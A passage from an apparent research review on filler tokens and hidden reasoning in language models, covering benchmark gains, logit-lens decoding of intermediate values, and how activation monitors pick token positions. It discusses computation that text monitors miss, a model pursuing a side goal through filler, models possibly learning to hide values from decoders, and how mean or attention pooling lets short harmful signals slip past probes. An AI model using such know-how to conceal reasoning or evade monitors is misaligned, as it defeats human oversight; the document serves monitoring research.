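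Pfau and colleagues use **quantifier depth** to describe the problems where filler should help. Quantifier depth is the number of "there is" or "for every" clauses nested inside one another. "Is there a 7 in the list?" has depth 1, "Are there two inputs that match?" has depth 2, and 3SUM has depth 3. Because attention compares positions in pairs, they expect filler to matter when the depth is greater than 2. With suitable position information, a transformer can solve a problem of depth $k$ on $n$ inputs with $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each combination of $k$ inputs. For 12 inputs and depth 3, that is 1,728 tokens, though the method of adding pairs needs far fewer. Researchers have conjectured, but not proved, that transformers can't solve such problems without extra tokens.

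Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and majority-vote gates, when the number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length. Earlier work had shown that padded transformers can't solve problems outside this class, so the new result was that they can solve every problem in it.

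In the proof, each blank token stands for one way of assigning input positions to the variables in a logical formula, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula. To evaluate "there is an $x$ such that...", a blank token attends to all the blank tokens whose assignments match its own on every variable except $x$, and checks whether the statement is true for any of those assignments.

The proof assumes idealised attention that goes only to the best-matching positions, and numerical precision that can grow slowly with input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the type of attention and the model's width make little difference, but precision matters. If precision stays fixed, padded transformers reach only AC⁰, a smaller class of circuits without majority votes.

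Merrill and Sabharwal also studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Looping adds sequential steps, while padding adds working space. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a later overview, makes the same distinction. A padded transformer can tell whether a route connects two points in a network if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most computer scientists believe no fixed number of layers is enough for this, even with filler.

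These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal say that attempts to make padding useful in practice have had mixed results. The attempts they describe include pause tokens, which Goyal and colleagues trained models to use for extra computation before answering.

### Greenblatt's tests on larger models

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that language models can benefit from filler without special training. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and then a new problem, with an instruction to reply immediately with just a number. In the filler condition, Greenblatt added a count after the problem, such as "Filler: 1 2 3", continuing to 100 or 300, and told the model that this would give it extra space to process the problem. In another condition, Greenblatt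 repeated the problem 5 or 10 times.

There were two sets of problems:

- **Arithmetic.** A program generated 3,000 expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. Some experiments used only 600 of them.
- **Competition maths.** These 907 problems came mostly from American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school contests. One asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs.

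With filler, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.2 to 51.0 percent on the competition problems and from 46.8 to 58.7 percent on arithmetic. The gain on the competition problems amounts to about 53 more correct answers out of 907. Both conditions used the same problems, and Opus 4.5 mostly got the same ones right each time, so Greenblatt used a paired t-test, which compares results problem by problem and removes variation due to problem difficulty. This gives a p-value of about 4 in 10 million. If the two conditions had used different problems, the same gain would have a p-value of about 0.01.

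The kind of filler made almost no difference. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 51 percent after counting to 300, 50 percent after repeated dots and 51 percent after 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text.

The table shows accuracy in percent for eight of the models. An asterisk marks results that did not differ significantly from the score without filler or repeats, at the 5 percent level:

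| Model | Arithmetic | With filler | With repeats | Competition | With filler | With repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2* | 33.3 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
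| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0* | 17.2* | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8* |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2 | 15.0* | 15.5* | 31.6 | 32.7* | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2* | 14.3* | 19.2 | 18.4* | 19.1* |

Of the 17 models Greenblatt tested with filler, five improved significantly on arithmetic and eight on the competition problems. Some of these results are fragile, because one or two of the 34 comparisons would pass the 5 percent threshold by chance even if filler did nothing. GPT-5.2 (p = 0.049) and DeepSeek V3 (p = 0.031) only just passed it on the competition problems, although Brauer and colleagues separately found that DeepSeek V3 solved more problems with dots. Greenblatt chose the amount of filler from longer experiments on Anthropic's models, so other models might do better with a different amount.

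Gemini 3 Pro's drop on arithmetic, from 53.2 to 31.8 percent, is the largest exception, but it may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Greenblatt couldn't switch off reasoning in the Gemini models and therefore counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. In later tests, some amounts of filler made these models reason much more often. If the same happened here, the score would have fallen even if the model's ability to do arithmetic without written reasoning had not.

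Repeating the problem usually worked at least as well as filler, and it worked better for Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.2. That makes sense, because the words at the start of a problem can't attend to the question at the end, but in a second copy they can attend to the whole first copy. Repetition therefore gives the model a second reading of the problem as well as extra positions.

The results probably differed between 2023 and 2025 because of changes in the models, not just in the tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are from about the same period as Lanham and colleagues' experiment, and neither benefited from filler on Greenblatt's problems. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, which Greenblatt tested only with repeats.

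Pfau and colleagues expected that adding whole numbers would be too simple for large models to benefit from filler, yet arithmetic gave Opus 4.5 its largest gain. Their prediction was about problems a model can't solve in one pass, whatever its weights. In practice, models fail at much easier problems, and extra positions can help with those too. Greenblatt cautions that the competition problems also involve a lot of calculation, so filler may be helping only with arithmetic.

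### Questions that combine several facts

A question like "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" requires a model to recall one fact and use it to look up another. Language models had been poor at answering such two-hop questions without written reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that learned invented facts during fine-tuning failed to combine two of them, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

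*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used only real facts, in combinations that a model was unlikely to have memorised. One three-hop question requires the model to add the atomic number of lanthanum to 1900, identify who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year, and give the day of the month on which the winner was born. Lanthanum's atomic number is 57, Albert Camus won in 1957, and he was born on the 7th. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly after a filler count to 300.

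| Model and question type | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others, because the service Greenblatt used might occasionally have failed to report some reasoning. Greenblatt estimated a bit under a 10 percent chance that this substantially inflated the results.

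Filler helps a lot on multi-hop questions even though the second lookup has to wait for the first. Two or three lookups can fit within a model's layers. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem and tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. Recalling facts from memory therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than chaining them. Filler might give a model more positions at which to recall the first fact in time for a later layer to use it, but we can't confirm this from accuracy figures.

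Newer models can do more of this reasoning without filler. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. One question was which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after (boron, because the inventor is Tesla). GPT-6 Astra always answered correctly, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30 percent of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70 percent and Sol scored zero.

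Subramani didn't test filler, so we don't know whether Astra benefits from it. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that looping explains much of the improvement, though OpenAI attributes it to greater general intelligence. If looping is responsible, the argument about a fixed number of layers still holds for each answer, but Astra performs more sequential steps than a model that runs its layers once.

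### Extra computation or a different prompt format

Filler also changes how a prompt looks, and language models are sensitive to that. Counting to 300, or telling the model it will get extra space, might make the prompt resemble situations where a correct answer is more likely. If this explains the gain, the wording should matter, and promising extra space should help even without the filler tokens. If the gain comes from computation at the extra positions instead, the wording shouldn't matter much, and the promise shouldn't help without the tokens.

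After a reader raised this possibility, Greenblatt tested it with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, with the usual explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The usual explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

Extra computation explains these results much better than the wording does, but irrelevant text might still improve answers in some other way, regardless of what the model computes there. If so, a short stretch might work as well as a long one. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 49.0 percent after counting to 30, 50.5 percent after counting to 100 and 51.0 percent after counting to 300. These scores don't settle the question, because they keep rising but most of the gain comes from the first 30 numbers.

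Putting the filler before the problem would be a better test. Filler tokens there can't attend to the problem, so if the gain comes from extra computation, it should mostly disappear. A more direct test is to change the activations at the filler positions, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots in DeepSeek V3.

Even if the gain comes from extra computation, it isn't clear what kind. Greenblatt suggested that models have a basic form of metacognition, with somewhat flexible control over what they compute at a meaningless token. One reader proposed that the model might just attempt the problem several times, which would raise the chance that one attempt succeeds. Greenblatt agreed that a less interesting explanation was possible.

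### What a text monitor would miss

In Greenblatt's experiments, the same 300 numbers follow every problem. The filler text therefore contains no information about the problem or any intermediate result, so even a better text monitor couldn't recover those results from it. A monitor might learn to decode reasoning hidden in a code, because that text does contain the information.

Filler can also look innocuous. *Preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote the filler themselves. The prompt contained an arithmetic problem and asked the model to write "the quick brown fox" up to 240 times before answering. Half the time, Opus 4.5 could solve problems with about five operations after one line of filler and about six after 240 lines. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 showed no clear benefit.

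Opus 4.5 was equally accurate whether it wrote the ordinary prose itself or the researcher supplied it, so the model doesn't seem to have been hiding information in its choice of words. Rewording a model's output before it continues can disrupt a hidden code, but it probably wouldn't remove the gain in accuracy here. An AI agent produces plenty of text, such as routine code or long summaries, that could serve the same purpose as the repeated phrase.

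So far, though, filler has replaced only a small amount of reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the competition problems when it could write out its reasoning, and filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between that score and its score without written reasoning. In the experiment with repeated phrases, the benefit levelled off at about 0.8 of an arithmetic operation, even when the filler took up 40 percent of the model's context window. On tasks that need a long chain of dependent steps, these models should still have to write down some of the steps, where a text monitor can read them.

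These experiments show that a text monitor can miss useful computation, but they do not show that the models were hiding anything or that a model would use filler to plan something harmful. The researchers told the models not to write out their reasoning, and the problems gave them no motive for concealment.

The limit on sequential steps matters more for safety than the filler gain, and it depends on the architecture. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and proposes measuring this limit as the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something a person could interpret, such as a written token. Looping a model's layers increases this depth, while 300 filler tokens hardly change it. A company that reported only this number would therefore disclose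 the effect of looping but not the extra parallel work that filler allows.

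## Reading the hidden steps in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Accuracy scores can show that filler helps a model, but not what the model does at the extra positions. To find out, Brauer and colleagues read the activations at the filler positions of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion), then swapped some of them between questions. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) had already used the logit lens to recover hidden steps from a small transformer, but that model, unlike DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, had been trained to solve 3SUM with filler.

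### Four tasks with a middle step that has a name

Every question requires at least one intermediate value that the model doesn't write down, such as Mozart's age at death. This gives the researchers a definite number or word to look for. Each prompt had five worked examples containing the same kind of filler as the question. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with one of the better amounts of it:

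| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

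The real equation prompts also define variables irrelevant to the question, and Kimi K2's version was slightly easier. DeepSeek V3's net gain on the sum of two facts is small. With counting as filler, 135 of 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right, so many others must have changed from right to wrong.

Filler before the question didn't help on these tasks, which suggests that the models use the extra positions after the question to work on it. Greenblatt's experiments lacked this control. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran it on Claude Opus 4.5 in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, with the word "pause" as filler. Accuracy on four-digit multiplication was 71.8 percent without filler, 73.4 percent with filler before the question and 80.7 percent with filler after it.

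The gains depend heavily on the task. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports no significant gain for DeepSeek V3 on generated arithmetic, and only a marginal one on competition maths. Baherwani and colleagues saw a similar split in the later DeepSeek V3.2, which gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on nested arithmetic. It isn't clear why equations benefit so much more than nested arithmetic, but it may be because they take about four operations, while the arithmetic problems take five to seven.

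### When the model writes the filler itself

A model in normal use would have to produce its own filler. Brauer and colleagues tested whether Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 that Moonshot AI trained to reason in writing, would do this. They gave it worked examples with filler dots and told it not to reason in words. In 1,300 attempts at the equations, it followed the format 71 percent of the time. It skipped the dots 21 percent of the time, wrote the wrong number of them 7 percent of the time, and reasoned in words 1 percent of the time.

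Among the attempts that followed the format, accuracy was 28.7 percent without filler, 39.2 percent with 25 dots and 45.8 percent with a count to 25. Excluding the other attempts could bias these figures if the model skipped the dots more often on certain problems. Baherwani and colleagues found a serious version of this problem in Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote out some reasoning in about 60 percent of its answers when it had to generate a count itself. But Kimi K2.5 rarely wrote out reasoning, and its accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 31 to 46 percent, when the researchers supplied the filler.

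So the gain doesn't depend on someone else inserting the dots. But the model still needed examples of what to do, and nobody has reported it adding dots spontaneously to get more computation.

### One sum, followed through DeepSeek V3

In the question about tungsten and carbon, the atomic numbers are 74 and 6, and the correct answer is 80. The question is followed by a line with the label "Filler:" and ten dots, and then the word "Answer:".

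Attention patterns suggest that information passes from the question to the filler and then to the answer. In a test on one-fact questions without filler, up to 15.8 percent of the answer position's attention went to the question, with the peak at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3 or 4 percent, while the filler received 13 percent when it was 10 tokens long and 18 percent when it was 100. Most of the remaining attention went to the instructions and worked examples in every case. In the middle layers, the filler positions gave 5 to 12 percent of their attention to the question. This evidence is preliminary, because a head can also attend strongly to a token whose value vector is close to zero and so copy almost nothing from it.

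Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and position and noted which number it ranked highest. On the 244 questions out of 1,000 that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, each value was easiest to read in a different place:

| Value | Where it was easiest to read | Layer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number (74) | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 79% |
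| Second number (6) | One of the dots | 51 | 58% |
| Sum (80) | The answer position | 59 | 88% |

The two atomic numbers peak at almost the same depth but at different positions, and the sum appears several layers later. This is what we would expect if filler lets a model recall facts in parallel and then combine them. Without filler, the sum is readable with the lens at the answer position when the model is right, but the two atomic numbers appear only weakly.

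The lens readings also suggest that in many wrong answers, the model recalled both atomic numbers but didn't add them correctly. When the researchers pooled the readings from all the filler positions, the two atomic numbers were the top two numbers in 55 percent of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, compared with 34 percent of its right ones. The correct sum was in the top two for 2 percent of wrong answers and 22 percent of right ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. The atomic numbers rank higher in wrong answers partly because the sum takes one of the top two places less often.

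Some of this contrast is unavoidable at the answer position, because a model about to give the wrong total can't also have the right total as its top candidate in the last layer. The pooled readings from the filler are more informative, and they also indicate that other tasks fail differently. On questions about capital cities, the city's name was in DeepSeek V3's top two for 58 percent of right answers and 48 percent of wrong ones, so some of those errors probably come from not recalling the city.

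For the equations, Brauer and colleagues compared filler with written reasoning. In the example above, the steps are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. With 25 dots, the values were spread over the dots, with later steps in later layers. The steps follow the same layer order when the model answers immediately without filler. So filler computation looks more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like silent step-by-step writing. The comparison is based on averaged heatmaps for one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that it shows two distinct algorithms.

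### Moving the filler's contents between questions

A readable value might still be a copy that the model doesn't use, like the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B. The researchers tested for this with the cache transplant mentioned earlier, in which one question runs with another question's filler. Suppose the model is asked for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), but the filler comes from a question asking for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). If the model relied entirely on the filler, it would answer 107.

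Over 500 pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11, and DeepSeek V3 gave it as its answer 13 percent of the time. That share was 22 percent in pairs where the model had originally got the other question right and this one wrong. The effect grew with the amount of filler.

The test shows that the filler's contents influence the answer, but a full swap occurred in only 13 percent of cases, far fewer than there would be if the filler were the only route to the answer. The answer position can still attend to Mozart's name in the cached original question, so it receives conflicting information.

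The same held for values that the model has to calculate. On 409 pairs of equation problems with different middle values, the other problem's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35 percent of cases, but only 6 percent became the other problem's answer, so most of the changes just broke the calculation. But damage alone would be unlikely to raise one particular number by more than 200 places.

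The most convincing test asked whether the positions where the lens can read a number are the ones that matter. For this, Brauer and colleagues returned to sums of two facts, with 50 dots:

1. They marked each filler position where, at one or more layers, the lens ranked the first number highest in over 15 percent of questions. This gave 12 of the 53 positions (the 50 dots and a few tokens around them).
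2. They paired questions with the same second element but different first elements, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon. Only the first number could then change the answer.
3. They transplanted the cache at all 53 positions, at just the 12, or at just the other 41.

| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | Ranks gained by the other answer | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
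| First | The 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

For the first number, 12 positions recovered 93 percent of the shift. The effect isn't additive, so the parts sum to more than the whole. Stricter thresholds left fewer positions and recovered less, which suggests that the model spreads each number over several positions.

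This evidence is much stronger than a probe result, because the positions where the values can be decoded are largely the same as the positions the model causally uses. But a transplant moves everything stored at a position, so it doesn't prove that the model uses the number in the form that the lens reads. The researchers also ran transplants only on DeepSeek V3, so for Kimi K2 they showed that the values are decodable but not that the model uses them.

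Baherwani and colleagues found no such concentration in Qwen3-235B. The model had to count the variables in a piece of code, and lists of animal names helped much more as filler than Fibonacci numbers. Patching one filler position from the animal run into the Fibonacci run recovered none of the difference, while patching the whole span in the early layers recovered over 90 percent. A probe for the answer also failed at any single position and worked only on the average over the span. But the patches measured what makes one kind of filler better than another, so they may have captured something other than the contents of a particular question. In a different test of the same model, on multiplication without worked examples, filler helped even when it couldn't attend to the question, so some gains from filler must have another cause.

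### A decoder that doesn't need the answer

To draw the heatmaps, the researchers had to know which value they were looking for. An auditor usually wouldn't, so they also built a four-stage decoder that works without training or labelled examples:

1. **Record.** Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and every filler position.
2. **Read and subtract.** Apply the logit lens in the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average at the same layer and position over all the questions.
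3. **Add up.** Sum what is left over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. **Interpret.** Give that list to an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ask what the model was thinking about.

If $P_{i,\ell,p}(t)$ is the probability the lens gives token $t$ at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ on question $i$, and $\bar{P}_{\ell,p}(t)$ is its average over questions, the total is roughly

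$$S_i(t) = \sum_{\ell,p}\left[P_{i,\ell,p}(t) - \bar{P}_{\ell,p}(t)\right]$$

Suppose the lens gives "74" a probability of 0.30 at some dot, and its average across questions is 0.02. That dot adds 0.28 to the total for "74". A full stop that gets 0.60 on every question adds nothing. With ten dots, subtracting the average raised Sonnet's accuracy on sums of two facts from 74 to 82 percent. The subtraction can also remove useful information. When the filler was a count, digits were common on every question, and subtracting their average lowered Haiku's accuracy by up to 11.5 points.

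One of the researchers' lists begins with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium" a little further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, which may be why "Californ" also appears.

The next table gives the share of correctly answered questions where the intermediate value was one of the top two candidates. For sums of two facts, both numbers had to be the top two candidates.

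| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The decoder succeeds 35 to 85 percent of the time without a judge and 82 to 94 percent with the better judge. Training a model to reason in writing doesn't seem to make these values harder to read. On Kimi K2.5, without a judge, both atomic numbers were in the top two for 80.6 percent of questions.

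### How much of this comes from the judge

An AI judge could score well by guessing, so Brauer and colleagues gave it the list from a different question. Accuracy fell to about 1 percent, which rules out guessing from the task alone. They then altered the lists for sums of two facts:

| What Sonnet received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Only the numbers on the list | 36.4% | 73.1% |
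| The full list, with the two correct numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |

Given only the numbers, Sonnet did about as well as a rule that takes the top two. It needs words like "boron" to identify the relevant numbers. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects candidates from the list rather than generating them.

That seems right for most of the improvement but not all of it. On DeepSeek V3, Sonnet still named both numbers 39 percent of the time after the researchers had removed them, slightly more often than they had originally appeared in the top two. Sonnet presumably worked them out from the element names. Those names were also in the question, so finding them at the filler positions shows only that DeepSeek V3 copied part of its input there.

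The equations are a cleaner test because their variable names are nonsense, which leaves a judge no context to use. The judges add almost nothing to the 82 percent that the decoder achieves alone. The decoder also does more than recover numbers from the prompt. The middle value, which the model had to calculate, was among the top five numbers 95 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the starting value, which the prompt states. When the middle value wasn't ranked first, the top number was usually the next step in the same calculation.

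### What the decoder can't read

The logit lens works best when there is a word for what the model is representing, and all four tasks have intermediate values that are numbers or names. An intention to deceive someone has no single token, although a capable judge might infer the intention from related words. The decoder also doesn't read attention patterns, and it would miss anything stored in directions that the output layer doesn't use. A Jacobian lens gave almost the same results for sums of two facts, with the same best layers and positions, but it also reads through the vocabulary, so the agreement doesn't address these limitations.

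The decoder skips the first half of the layers, where the logit lens is unreliable. Better lenses may help there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a modified Jacobian lens that finds intermediate values more often than the original in all but the smallest models. Its advantage is largest in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The models also had no reason to hide what they were doing. Baherwani and colleagues came a little closer to such a case by telling Claude Opus 4.5 to answer multiplication problems normally, but to reply "N/A" whenever the answer was odd. Filler raised its success on the odd answers from 33.5 to 44.5 percent without making it worse at multiplication. So a model can use filler for a second goal alongside its main task, though filler helped little with harder rules and the goal was written in the model's instructions. We don't know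 whether the decoder would work on a model rewarded during training for avoiding it. Such a model might learn to keep its intermediate values in a form that the lens can't translate.

The hidden steps here are also small compared with what newer models can do. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that models like GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, even when the models can't write out their reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a further jump in this ability. The decoder needs a model's full activations, and OpenAI hasn't released the weights of either model, so only OpenAI could run it on them.

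### Knowing where to look

Brauer and colleagues argue that computation that doesn't appear in a model's text can still be audited, so reading activations is a useful complement to reading the text. Their evidence supports this for simple calculations in two large models. This is encouraging, because a reader can learn almost nothing from a row of dots. But the researchers had inserted the dots themselves and knew to look for the relevant activations between the question and the answer.

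The decoder relies on that knowledge in several ways. Subtracting an average at each position only makes sense if the position plays the same role in every prompt, as the fifth dot does here but no position does in a stream of unrelated conversations. The judge didn't see the question, but its instructions described the model's task as a calculation and requested two numbers. For questions whose answer was a city, mentioning that in the instructions raised accuracy by up to 13 points.

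Even when the region is known, the best position to read within it can be hard to predict. The first atomic number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", so a monitor that read only the dots would have missed the clearest copy. The best position for the second number moved four places later, in a row of only ten dots, when the researchers switched from a compressed version of DeepSeek V3, with 4 bits per weight, to the original, with 8. A monitor that reads only one dot could therefore stop working after a routine change in how a company serves the model.

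Reading every position avoids that problem, but it takes more storage and adds noise. Saving the activations took about 50 megabytes per question, for prompts with at most 100 or so filler positions. On one-fact questions, the decoder ranked the correct value first 66 percent of the time with 10 dots and 41 percent with 100, although the value usually stayed in the top two or three. An AI agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens, and nobody has tested whether the decoder could find a hidden calculation in one without being told where it was.

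## Which positions activation monitors read, and what each rule can miss

Unlike Brauer and colleagues, who inserted the dots themselves, the designers of a monitor for live traffic must decide in advance which token positions it reads and how it combines them. Most monitors follow one of five position rules: read one fixed token, average over many tokens, take the highest score, learn which tokens matter, or read a grid of several layers and positions together.

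### One fixed token

The rule that takes the least compute is to read the same position in every text, usually the last token. This works well if attention has already gathered the relevant information there. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared several rules for one detector across 20 domains. The detector's average AUROC was 0.952 at the last token, 0.932 for the mean over the response, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens.

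Whether it is better to read the last token or average over tokens can depend on the behaviour being detected. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of text. For sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim, the best last-token probe scored 0.879 and the best averaging probe 0.825. For recognising high-stakes situations, the last-token probe scored 0.687 and the averaging probe 0.774. The sycophantic and honest replies followed a template and differed only near the end, while evidence about the stakes can appear anywhere in a conversation.

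Moving a probe a short distance can also change its score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes at eleven positions predicted a marker in the model's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.66 at the assistant header (the template tokens that open the model's turn) but only 0.51 at the end of the user's message. Most of the scores were close to chance, and with 110 combinations a few would be high by luck, so this only hints that template tokens can be worth reading.

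### Averaging, and how it hides a short signal

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, averaged a probe's scores for each token to get the final score. As Bajwa and Poesio describe the method, the probe was trained on pairs of texts in which Llama-3.3-70B stated the same fact under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The averaged score reached an AUROC of 0.964 on a separate set of lies told in role-play.

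Bajwa and Poesio reused this design and probed only the response. The system prompt contained the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe that read the prompt could have succeeded by detecting that word. Leaving positions out can therefore make a probe more trustworthy.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activation vectors over every token of the prompt and classify the average. Their classifier can capture more complicated patterns than a linear probe, but no classifier can recover details lost in the averaging.

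For example, suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the probe's score at each one is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Something harmful raises the score by 4 at five adjacent tokens.

- **Mean over all tokens.** The mean rises by $5 \times 4/1000 = 0.02$. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032, so the rise is smaller than the usual random variation. With a threshold that flags 5 percent of harmless texts, the monitor would catch only about 16 percent of these signals.
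- **Highest five-token average.** The window that covers the signal averages about 4, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. In a harmless text, the chance that any window averages above 2 is less than 0.4 percent. A threshold of 2 therefore catches almost every signal and raises very few false alarms.
- **Highest single token.** To keep false alarms as rare as with the window, the threshold would have to be about 4.5. The monitor would miss about 15 percent of the signals.
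- **Any rule that excludes those five tokens.** The scores it uses are the same with or without the signal, so it can do no better than guessing.

The five-token window works so well partly because it is as wide as the signal. If only one token scored 4 higher, the window's average would rise by 0.8, and dozens of windows in a harmless text would average that much by chance.

The mean becomes less sensitive as the text gets longer. In this example, the rise divided by the standard error is $20/\sqrt{n}$ for a text of $n$ tokens, which is 4 at 25 tokens and 0.02 at a million.

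In real activations, neighbouring tokens have correlated scores, which makes window averages noisier than they are here. Attention can also copy the signal to later tokens, so a rule that skips the original five tokens may still detect it.

### Maximum and window rules at Google and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues ran into severe dilution while developing Google's Gemini probes. They hid requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts filled with code, some close to a million tokens long. Except where the table says otherwise, they trained the probes on short prompts only:

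| Position rule | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Learned attention within ten-token windows, then the highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-trained probe, using only the highest-scoring token for each head | 0.0% | 44.0% |

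A learned-attention probe weights each token using a softmax, much like the model's own attention heads. If a harmful token's matching score is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets 60 percent of the weight in a prompt of 100 tokens but less than 0.02 percent in a prompt of 900,000. Training the probe on long prompts fixed this problem but was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues chose the window rule for further experiments.

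Taking the highest single score avoids dilution, but a high score on any one token can cause a false alarm. The last probe in the table caught every long attack but also flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts.

Anthropic also uses a sliding window. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every token of an exchange with Claude. Anthropic trains the probe on scores averaged over a window, so that one token with an unusually high score can't flag a whole conversation. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, so many more false alarms are acceptable than for a monitor that acts alone.

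According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. In 198,000 attempts to get around it, testers found one serious vulnerability.

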